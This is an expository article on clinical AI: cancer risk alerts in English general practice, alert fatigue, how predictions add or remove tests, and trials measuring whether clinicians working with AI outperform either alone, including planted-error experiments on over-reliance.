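Some English GPs have software that calculates a patient's risk of cancer from the symptoms, test results and age in the record. It shows an alert if the risk of any of six cancers reaches 2%. National guidance recommends an urgent referral at 3%, and the lower alert threshold gives the GP a chance to ask about other symptoms first. A large randomised trial called ERICA is testing whether these tools lead to earlier diagnosis.

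Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration*, timed consultations in 13 of the trial's practices. Consultations with an alert lasted about four minutes longer than those without, after adjustment for differences such as whether they were by telephone. English GPs often have only ten minutes per patient. Patients who trigger a cancer alert are likely to have more to discuss, which may explain some of the extra time.

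Fletcher and colleagues found no significant increase in the length of half-day sessions and conclude that workload is no reason to avoid the tools, but their results support this only weakly. They estimated that a session ran six minutes longer, with a range from about two minutes shorter to 13 minutes longer. The software produced 6,082 alerts during the study, but the researchers could link alerts to only 1,091 consultations, partly because many appeared when a GP had opened the record for another task. The study did not measure the time GPs spent on those alerts.

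At a risk of 2%, one alert in 50 concerns a patient who has the cancer. If each alert takes four minutes, a GP spends 200 minutes on alerts for every patient with the cancer, not counting any tests. That might be a good use of time if the GP would otherwise have missed the cancer, but often the GP already suspects it.

Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, interviewed 18 GPs who used the tools in the trial. The GPs valued them as protection against missing a cancer but said that many alerts concerned patients who had already had the relevant tests or were waiting for them. One reason is that the software can use only the symptoms a GP has entered as codes, and GPs tend to code a symptom when they already think it is important. One GP said they had already started looking for the diagnosis by the time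 they coded such a symptom. The GP and the software therefore rely on much of the same information.

Clinicians who see many unhelpful alerts may stop paying attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue. One GP expected to end up "not really noticing" them. Clinicians may then miss correct alerts as well as false ones. If GPs read only half of the alerts from a tool with a sensitivity of 90%, its effective sensitivity is 45%. Experience doesn't easily correct the habit, because a GP who ignores alerts for patients with a 2% risk will be right 98% of the time.

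Hospital sepsis alerts have a similar problem. The AI Craftspeople Guild, a group critical of commercial AI screening, cites tests in which a sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals had an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure fell to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the sepsis. These numbers are second-hand, but if they are right, the model gave clinicians no useful warning of sepsis before they recognised it themselves.

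Nobody yet knows whether the English cancer alerts are worth the time. Skyline's *ERICA Study Powerpoint* describes a trial of 477 practices. The aim was to raise the proportion of cancers diagnosed at stage 1 or 2 by 4 to 5%, and data collection was due to end in March 2024. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *A pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial of electronic risk-assessment for cancer*, lists no results. In October 2026, Abel, who works at the university running the trial, still described the tools as being on trial (*Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog*, 2026).

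### A risk figure nobody asked for

Alex Burns, a GP in Cornwall who is studying these tools, describes one of the alerts in *Decontextualized Risk Information*. Mrs O, aged 80, had broken her hip when a car hit her. The operation left her anaemic, and the hospital asked Burns to check that she was recovering. When he opened her record, a warning appeared: "7% risk of bowel cancer." She saw it too, and looked at him in despair.

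The software had combined Mrs O's anaemia with her age. Bowel cancer can bleed, so anaemia in an older person is a reason to look for it, but there was a much better explanation for hers. Her case is almost literally the broken leg in Meehl's example, a fact the formula had not taken into account.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this fact could matter. Suppose that 0.5% of women her age have an undiagnosed bowel cancer. For anaemia to raise the risk to 7%, its likelihood ratio must be about 15. The ratio is high because few women without bowel cancer are anaemic. But many women are anaemic shortly after a hip operation, whether or not they have cancer. If 90% of those with cancer and 60% of those without it are anaemic at that point, the ratio is 1.5 and Mrs O's risk is about 0.75%, well below the threshold for an urgent referral.

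Burns calls such a figure decontextualised risk information, meaning information about a possible diagnosis that enters a consultation without the clinician asking for it. It may come from software, a wearable device, a private test or another doctor. In another of his examples, a colleague had ordered a D-dimer test, which helps to rule out blood clots, for a breathless woman of 40. The test was positive, although her heavy periods and severe anaemia explained the breathlessness.

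A doctor normally orders a test because something about the patient suggests the disease. Researchers measure the test's accuracy in patients whom doctors chose to test. If everybody gets the test, the pre-test probability is lower, and the likelihood ratio may also be different. A doctor who reads the result as if someone had ordered the test on suspicion will therefore often overestimate the patient's risk.

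Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, presented three invented cases to nine GPs. Each patient appeared to have a minor problem, and the GPs planned to manage it without an urgent referral. The researchers then revealed a sepsis score, a positive D-dimer or a lung cancer risk that pointed to something serious.

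The new information tended to dominate the consultation. One GP said it hadn't changed the likely diagnosis but had changed how the consultation felt. Several worried about being sued, because anyone investigating a missed diagnosis would now find the figure in the record. Some would order a test or refer the patient mainly to protect themselves, which doctors call defensive medicine. Others would override the figure after discussing it with the patient or a colleague.

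A doctor who ignores the 7% prediction may have to defend that choice years later, so an alert can change what the doctor does even if it doesn't change their mind.

The study can't show how often this happens. All nine GPs worked in Cornwall, some already knew Burns, and the researchers designed the figures to conflict with the GPs' opinions. They also chose urgent diseases because GPs in the pilot had often preferred to wait and repeat the test. In many real cases, waiting would be sensible and inexpensive.

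Doctors may also benefit from information they didn't request, because people who have settled on a diagnosis tend to look for evidence that supports it, and someone who hasn't thought of a disease won't ask about its risk. The GPs in both studies accepted this. An alert is most likely to help a doctor who doesn't know the patient, and such encounters are becoming more common as continuity of care declines.

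### Worry and burden for patients

Patients bear part of the burden of every false alarm. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a review of research on how doctors communicate uncertainty, describes patients who waited a long time for results and were very anxious. Many did not fully understand why they were having invasive and sometimes painful tests. Patients may also have to travel, take time off work and, in some countries, pay part of the bill. The man with the nodule would have to find someone to look after his wife during each hospital visit.

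A precise figure doesn't necessarily make this easier. Some GPs interviewed by Burns, Fletcher and colleagues thought patients had a right to see their own risk, while others thought a percentage would only frighten them. Hearing that their risk is 3% can persuade a patient to attend an appointment or reassure them that they probably don't have cancer, and the GP can't always tell in advance which it will do.

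Once the 7% figure is in Mrs O's record, telling her about it may cause weeks of worry over a risk that doesn't really apply to her, but not telling her means withholding something in her own record. A doctor who discusses a test before ordering it can ask what the patient wants to know, whereas an automatic alert appears before the doctor has had the chance to ask.

### Predictions that remove tests

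Better prediction can also spare people tests. Doctors already order many that find nothing, and they can't always tell which ones to leave out.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency physicians decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and compared its predictions with the physicians' decisions. A physician who tests a patient with a low predicted risk might be making a mistake, or might have noticed something missing from the algorithm's data. To find out which, the researchers looked at what later happened to the patients.

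Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that physicians tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. Physicians also left predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom then came to harm. *Who is Tested for Heart Attack and Who Should Be* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, found that the average test was just about worth its cost, but tests on the lowest-risk patients were very poor value.

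These results could be misleading if tested patients differed from untested ones in ways the records don't show. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared patients who arrived during shifts with more testing to those who arrived during shifts with less. Patients don't choose their shift, so this comparison shows how additional testing affects otherwise similar people. It supported the same conclusions.

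Financial incentives can't easily explain why the same physicians test both too much and too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest instead that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Dawes similarly found that experts know which facts matter but combine them poorly.

A general campaign to reduce testing would therefore be a mistake, because it would also discourage tests that patients need. Suppose a hospital tests 100 patients with a 1% risk of a heart attack and fails to test 100 others with a 15% risk. Giving the same 100 tests to the second group would find about 15 heart attacks instead of one. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer proposes cutting tests for low-risk patients and giving only some of those tests to untested high-risk patients, which would improve care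 and lower its cost.

Whether an AI adds or removes tests depends largely on how many people would be tested without it. A prediction can only remove tests in a group where everyone would otherwise be tested, and can only add them where nobody would. Most users of the Dutch app would probably not have seen a doctor that year about the spots they photographed, so the app had many more chances to add a visit than to remove one. Wakkee's team also asked 50 patients who already wanted to see their GP about a spot whether they would still go if the app rated it low risk. Half said they would stay home, although people don't always do what they say they will.

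*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of AI at a later stage, after a GP has urgently referred a patient to a skin specialist. One system, DERM, detected 96.1% of malignant growths and correctly cleared 65.4% of the others. If 60 of 1,000 referred growths were malignant, DERM would spare about 615 people an unnecessary appointment and miss about two cancers. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement that depends on how soon someone would notice the missed cancers and on what other patients gain from the shorter queue.

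These are calculations of what could happen if doctors acted on the predictions. To skip a test, a doctor has to trust a negative result, and the evidence on whether doctors do is discouraging. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, Danish physicians dropped a planned antibiotic less often after a negative AI result than after an equally accurate negative dipstick. The GPs in Burns's studies feared missing a disease more than ordering an unnecessary test. If doctors act on the AI's positive results but not on its negative ones, even an accurate AI will increase testing.

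### When a signal is worth its cost

A signal is worth having only if it can change what someone does and the expected benefit of that change outweighs the expense and other burdens of obtaining the signal and acting on it. A second reading that only repeats the radiologist's is not worth having, even if it is free. The 7% warning about Mrs O could not improve the decision of a doctor who knew about her operation, but it could lead a doctor who was unaware of it to refer her.

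The AI that screened 10,000 people, finding 90 cases and raising 495 false alarms, can illustrate the sum. The following values are invented, and setting real ones would take judgement. Suppose 18 of the 90 people are overdiagnosed and each loses the equivalent of 100 days of healthy life to unnecessary treatment. The other 72 gain 200 days each if nobody would otherwise have found their disease in time. Each additional person who goes through follow-up loses the equivalent of 10 days to tests and worry, and other patients lose a total of 4 days because the follow-up uses clinicians' time and lengthens the queue.

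| Days of healthy life | Doctors would have found none of the 72 in time | Doctors would have found 50 of the 72 in time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier treatment | +14,400 | +4,400 |
| Overdiagnosis | −1,800 | −1,800 |
| Tests and worry | −5,850 | −5,350 |
| Effect on other patients | −2,340 | −2,140 |
| Total | **+4,410** | **−4,890** |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, it does more harm than good because it mostly finds people doctors would have found anyway, while nearly all of its false alarms still need follow-up. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% would remove 396 of those alarms and turn the loss of 4,890 days into a gain of about 650.

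## Complementarity: trials of clinicians working with AI

Whether the screening AI did good or harm depended on how many cases doctors would have found without it. When a doctor and an AI both work on a case, their joint result should be compared with what each would have achieved alone.

Complementarity means that a clinician with AI does better than either the clinician or the AI alone. It is easy to confuse with the weaker result that a clinician does better with AI than without it. Suppose doctors in a trial diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own and 78% with an AI. The AI has helped them, but this is complementarity only if the AI alone would have diagnosed fewer than 78% correctly.

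| AI alone | Doctor with AI | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | Yes, 8 points better than the doctor |
| 75% | 78% | Yes, 3 points better than the AI |
| 90% | 78% | No, 12 points worse than the AI |

A trial can therefore show complementarity only if it has three arms (groups whose results the researchers compare): clinicians alone, the AI alone, and clinicians with the AI, all tested on the same cases and scored the same way. Many trials leave out the AI alone because the researchers want to know whether a tool helps its users. That question is reasonable if a doctor has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons. But a hospital can't learn from such a trial whether adding a doctor improves on the AI alone.

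### What experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small tasks online, so only part of this evidence is medical.

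Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g, so that they could compare such different tasks. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.53 to 0.74. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so there was no complementarity on average.

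The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) when the AI was better.

Some of the average shortfall may be a statistical artefact. Each experiment compares the combination with the better of two measured scores, the person's alone and the AI's alone, and the better score is more likely to have benefited from luck. This effect is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good, so it can't explain large losses where the AI was much better.

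Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one experiment, in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. This skill would matter a great deal because in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

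A rough calculation shows how much, assuming that the person and the AI make their errors independently and that the person keeps any answer on which they agree. With the birds, exactly one of them is right on 36% of the photographs. To reach 90% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of these cases, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. With the hotel reviews, exactly one is right on 48%, and people picked the right answer in only about 60% of these cases. They would have been right in 69% if they had always followed the AI.

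A combination is therefore complementary only if the person settles more disagreements correctly than they would by always siding with whichever of the two is more accurate overall. This gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor who is right 75% of the time can settle three-quarters of the disagreements correctly. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the doctor reaches 88%, which is better than the AI alone. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same doctor reaches 92%, which is much better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

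Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, and found almost the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

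Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included the AI alone, so the rest can't show complementarity even where it exists. For the update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some individual figures are probably wrong. But the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

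The average gain seems to be smaller for doctors using language models. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a gain of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) from an expanded version with 42 studies. That gain would move a doctor from the middle of the unassisted group to about its 59th percentile. Both versions compare doctors with and without a language model, so they measure the weaker result.

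### Giving doctors a chatbot

In late 2023, the best-known trial of this kind, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with their usual resources, such as medical reference sites, or with those resources plus the language model GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them.

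For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (−4 to 8).

Goh and colleagues also gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had refined. Its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians working without it (interval 2 to 30). The interval is wide because this arm had only three runs through the six cases.

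Doctors with access to a system that could score 92% scored 76%. This is the opposite of complementarity, and it surprised many people, including the researchers. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts. Other possible explanations are that the doctors stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these explanations, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

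The same review notes that the interval rules out a large benefit from access but not a modest one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points and assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points for scores. With that standard deviation, the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations reported for the 42 studies would be about 3.6 points. A trial of this size would usually fail to detect such a gain, so its result is compatible with the later research and shouldn't count as evidence that language models don't help doctors.

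A similar trial at the same three institutions tested decisions about what to do next, and it did find a gain. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 physicians to answer open-ended questions about five written cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

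Management decisions depend on judgement as well as prediction, and these questions had no single right answer. The scoring came from a Delphi process, in which experts give opinions over several rounds until they largely agree. A higher score therefore means GPT-4 brought the physicians closer to what those experts would do, which may not be what a particular patient would want.

### A tool designed for collaboration

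If the doctors in the first trial did badly because they prompted GPT-4 badly, a system with a good built-in prompt should help them more. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this about a year later in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, criticise each diagnosis and invite the doctor to discuss it.

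The trial had 70 doctors and reused the cases and scoring method of Goh and colleagues. Twenty-seven doctors pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before answering. The other 43 first wrote an answer using their usual resources, then gave the AI the case and their answer. They could revise their answer after reading the reply.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
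| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored 9.9 points higher (4.7 to 15) than with usual resources when the AI answered first, and 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6) when they answered first. Assisted doctors no longer scored clearly below the AI alone, but they didn't outscore it, so this is still not complementarity.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the design of the tool, because the AI alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. This is plausible, since every doctor in the new trial had to give the AI the whole case. But other things had also changed between the trials. The researchers report that the share of participants who had never used generative AI fell from 32% to 8%.

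The study also had no separate group of doctors working without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who then saw the AI's opinion, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from looking at the case a second time. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first had only one attempt, so their higher score is harder to explain this way, although it comes from different people.

### Who should go first

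Doctors who read the AI's answer first may fail to think of anything else, while those who answer first may be reluctant to change their minds. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no clear difference in overall score, with the AI-first group ahead by 3.0 points (−1.7 to 7.6). That group was ahead by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the part covering the final diagnosis and next steps.

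The AI may be part of the reason. The researchers checked how often the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 58 cases. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI had answered first, but in 48% when the AI had already read the doctor's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer.

An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is a less useful second opinion because its information overlaps more with the doctor's. It can also mislead the doctor. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and then sees it at the top of the AI's list will feel more confident, although the AI may have put it there because the doctor did. This is correlation neglect again, but here the doctor caused the overlap by showing the AI their answer.

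One remedy is to give the AI only the case and have the doctor commit to an answer separately, so that neither can copy the other, and then compare the two answers. In the trial, the doctors who went first formed an independent opinion, but the AI did not. After reading its reply, these doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

Doctors' opinions can also improve an AI's answer. Lam and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Digital Health*) tested five language models on 35 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident doctors made better lists of diagnoses after seeing the list from the best model, OpenAI's o1. The models also did better after the researchers gave them the pooled lists of several doctors, but a single doctor's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made its answer worse.

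The doctors evidently contributed something the models lacked, even though both had read the same record. The advantage of pooling fits this explanation, because several doctors are less likely to share a mistake than a correct idea. It also suggests that doctors could supply opinions and let the AI make the final list, an arrangement the other trials didn't test.

### Good advice that doctors left out

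GPT-4 is now several generations old, and one might expect a better model to help doctors more. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a safety test from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In April 2026 they used it for a randomised trial of GPT-5.4 with 101 fully qualified US physicians in general fields such as family medicine.

Each physician wrote management plans for six patients. They could not use AI for two of the patients, could use GPT-5.4 through a chat window for another two, and could use anything, including commercial medical AI, for the last two. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. Plans lost marks for including harmful actions and for leaving out necessary ones, with larger deductions for more dangerous mistakes.

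The physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but the gains were modest, and their scores remained below those of the leading models alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged the supplied GPT-5.4, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the physician then left out of the plan.

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The physicians and the AI could therefore have complemented each other, but the physicians didn't combine the AI's advice with their own plans in this way.

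An example shows why this isn't automatic. Suppose a patient needs ten equally important actions. A doctor's plan contains five of them and one harmful action. The AI recommends six of the ten and a different harmful action. The score combines precision (the share of a plan's actions that are appropriate) with recall (the share of the appropriate actions that the plan contains) as follows:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

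| Plan | Appropriate actions | Harmful actions | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% | 0.63 |
| AI | 6 | 1 | 86% | 60% | 0.71 |
| Both plans together, if they share 3 appropriate actions | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Both plans together, if they share 5 appropriate actions | 6 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |

Combining a doctor's plan with an AI's produces a better plan than either alone when the two omit different things. If the AI's plan already includes everything useful in the doctor's, combining them only adds the doctor's mistakes. The trial's result therefore shows that the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's omitted different things.

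The evidence for the combined plans has two weaknesses, though. Wu and colleagues compared them with GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it, often after a single short question. A complete case description and a good prompt would have made GPT-5.4 harder to beat. The specialists also rated only medical harm to the patient, not expense or the burden on the health system. Following every suggestion from two sources means more tests and appointments, which could cause delays for other patients, and the scores don't include those delays.

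### Faster but not more accurate

A trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model system with European approval for medical use, produced a different result. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The physicians diagnosed three cases from published reports, either with Prof. Valmed or in their usual way.

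Physicians using Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the other physicians. When any of three diagnoses could count, physicians using the system were correct 49.2% of the time and the others 39.2%, but this difference could be due to chance. The system alone scored 33.3% and 47.6% on these two measures, almost the same as the physicians who used it.

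Physicians who used Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds on average, compared with 206 for the others. If accuracy really is unchanged, a clinic could use the time saved to see more patients. But the physicians with Prof. Valmed were overconfident, with an average confidence of 57% in diagnoses that were right 33% of the time. Overconfidence might lead them to skip a test that would have revealed a mistake.

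Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with medical students, reported in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*. Students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone, so this is a case of complementarity. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over from students working on rheumatology cases to experienced doctors treating patients.

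### Why some trials found gains

The students with the language model spent much longer on each case than the students without it. Four of the trials reported how long participants took with and without AI, and AI slowed them down only in the two trials with clear gains.

| Trial | Change in time per case with AI | Change in score or accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 112 seconds shorter | No clear difference |
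| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 82 seconds shorter, possibly by chance | No clear difference |
| Management decisions with GPT-4 | About 119 seconds longer | Higher |
| Medical students (Roemer and colleagues) | 218 seconds longer | Higher |

This fits the idea that combining two opinions takes effort. A doctor who uses the AI's answer to replace some of their own thinking saves time but contributes less, while one who works through the case and then checks the AI's suggestions against their own reasoning needs longer. But four trials with different tasks are far too few to establish this, and the doctors may have spent the extra time only on reading long answers. Longer conversations with the AI don't seem to help either, because physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues who sent more messages didn't write better plans.

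In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a language model's advice also had a large effect on physicians' accuracy. Compared with physicians without AI, those given the standard output did 5.0 points better (−1.8 to 11.8) and those given a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better (−4.0 to 9.0). Either difference could be due to chance. A list may be less helpful because it leaves the physician with the hardest step, choosing between the diagnoses.

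The earlier research across many fields suggested that AI explanations made no difference, and in 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to pay less attention to them. In their 2026 update, AI that explained its answers was associated with larger gains for people, perhaps because language models give more useful explanations than earlier systems did. Complementarity was more common when people and AI did separate parts of a task than when both worked on all of it.

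Doctors also have more to gain from AI where they know little. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic physicians on 40 cases before and after they saw suggestions from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among physicians of intermediate seniority and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. Specialists did better than non-specialists at first, but the two groups no longer differed significantly after seeing the AI's suggestions.

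A general physician may never have seen most of these diseases, so a suggested diagnosis can help more than any amount of further thought. The physician can then check whether it fits. Recognising a correct diagnosis is usually easier than thinking of it, and this difference may be the most promising basis for complementarity in medicine.

But both studies compared doctors before and after seeing the AI's answer, and the Prof. Valmed trial shows how misleading this can be. Physicians in that trial got 22% of their diagnoses right before using the system and 33% after, which a simple before-and-after study would have reported as a gain of 11 points. Doctors in the comparison group, who used their ordinary resources, did just as well, so the system was better than no help but no better than the help doctors already had. Rare diseases are the kind of thing a doctor would look up anyway. Some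 of the large gains in orthopaedics might also shrink if measured against a similar comparison group.

### What written cases can show

In most of these trials, the doctor and the AI read the same written description of a patient, which removes one of the main reasons to expect complementarity. The emergency physicians whom Alur and colleagues studied had useful information that the score lacked, but a doctor reading a written case has the same facts as the AI and can only interpret them differently.

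The AI isn't really working alone in these trials either. Before it read anything, a clinician had questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down. The man with the nodule might have mentioned his weight loss only because his doctor asked about it. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore measures only how well it interprets facts that someone else collected. Collecting them is a separate ability, which some newer systems have.

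Everett and colleagues add that written cases may suit language models particularly well, because their training text contains many similar ones. The doctors were also working without the patient, colleagues and follow-up visits they normally rely on. Both points suggest that the gap between doctors and AI is smaller in a clinic than in these trials, although nobody can tell from written cases how much smaller.

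*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is somewhat closer to practice because the AI assisted physicians during the consultation. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 65% of 120 consultations without the AI and 75% of 140 with it. The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). This gain is larger than in most of the trials with written cases, but the interval is wide and includes small gains.

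The scoring is another limitation. Everett and colleagues used a 19-point scheme that gives 15 points for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them, and only 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps. A language model lists this evidence thoroughly every time, whereas a busy doctor may see the answer immediately and not write down why the alternatives are wrong. That difference could explain some of the AI's lead in these trials. But it can't explain all the benefits of assistance, because doctors who consulted the AI second also improved on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

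The scoring by Wu and colleagues has a similar bias towards completeness. An AI grader compared each plan with the specialists' list and often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it. Many of the missing actions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which a physician might consider too obvious to write down.

Even an accurate score would be only a rough guide to what happens to patients. Yesil Science notes that most of the 42 studies in the expanded analysis by Tretow and colleagues were preprints or took place in simulated settings. A doctor can't correct a wrong diagnosis after a written test case ends, but in a clinic the doctor may order a test that rules it out or see the patient again a week later. An AI that corrects the mistake on the first day could save the life of a patient with sepsis, but may change very little for a patient with a sore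 shoulder who is coming back anyway.

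## Over-reliance, distrust and loss of skill

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Some doctors in these trials left good advice out of their plans, and others were too confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician overrides it | Distrust | Appropriate reliance |

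Automation bias, giving AI output more weight than it deserves, leads to over-reliance, while automation neglect, giving it too little, leads to distrust. The same clinician can make both mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. If the doctor switches to the AI's answer 60 times without knowing when the AI is right, the doctor will probably accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

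| | AI is right (60) | AI is wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switches to the AI's answer | 36 | 24 |
| Doctor keeps their own answer | 24 | 16 |

This doctor follows the AI exactly as often as it is right, so their level of trust looks perfect. But they make 24 errors of over-reliance and 24 of distrust, and get 52 answers right, when always following the AI would have given them 60. If they trusted the AI more, they would switch to its answer more often in both columns, which would reduce errors of distrust but increase errors of over-reliance. To reduce both, the doctor has to get better at recognising which of the AI's answers are wrong.

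Defining over-reliance as following advice that turns out to be wrong can be unfair in a single case. By this definition, a doctor who follows a very reliable AI the one time it is wrong has over-relied on it, even if following it was sensible. Researchers therefore look at many cases, and they often plant errors in the advice to see whether clinicians notice.

### Experiments with planted errors

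Doctors followed faulty computer advice long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the result in a quarter of cases.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger test that Jabbour and colleagues ran in 2022 and 2023. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

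The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw explanations based on the X-ray. For the biased models, these explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
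|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and even that could be due to chance. The clinicians could have seen that the AI was using the wrong information, but evidently most of them didn't draw the right conclusion.

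The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the ordinary one raised it. An AI that gave biased predictions for some patients and ordinary ones for the rest would lower accuracy overall if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). Half the predictions in the experiment were biased, a much higher share than a hospital should expect from a tool it has tested.

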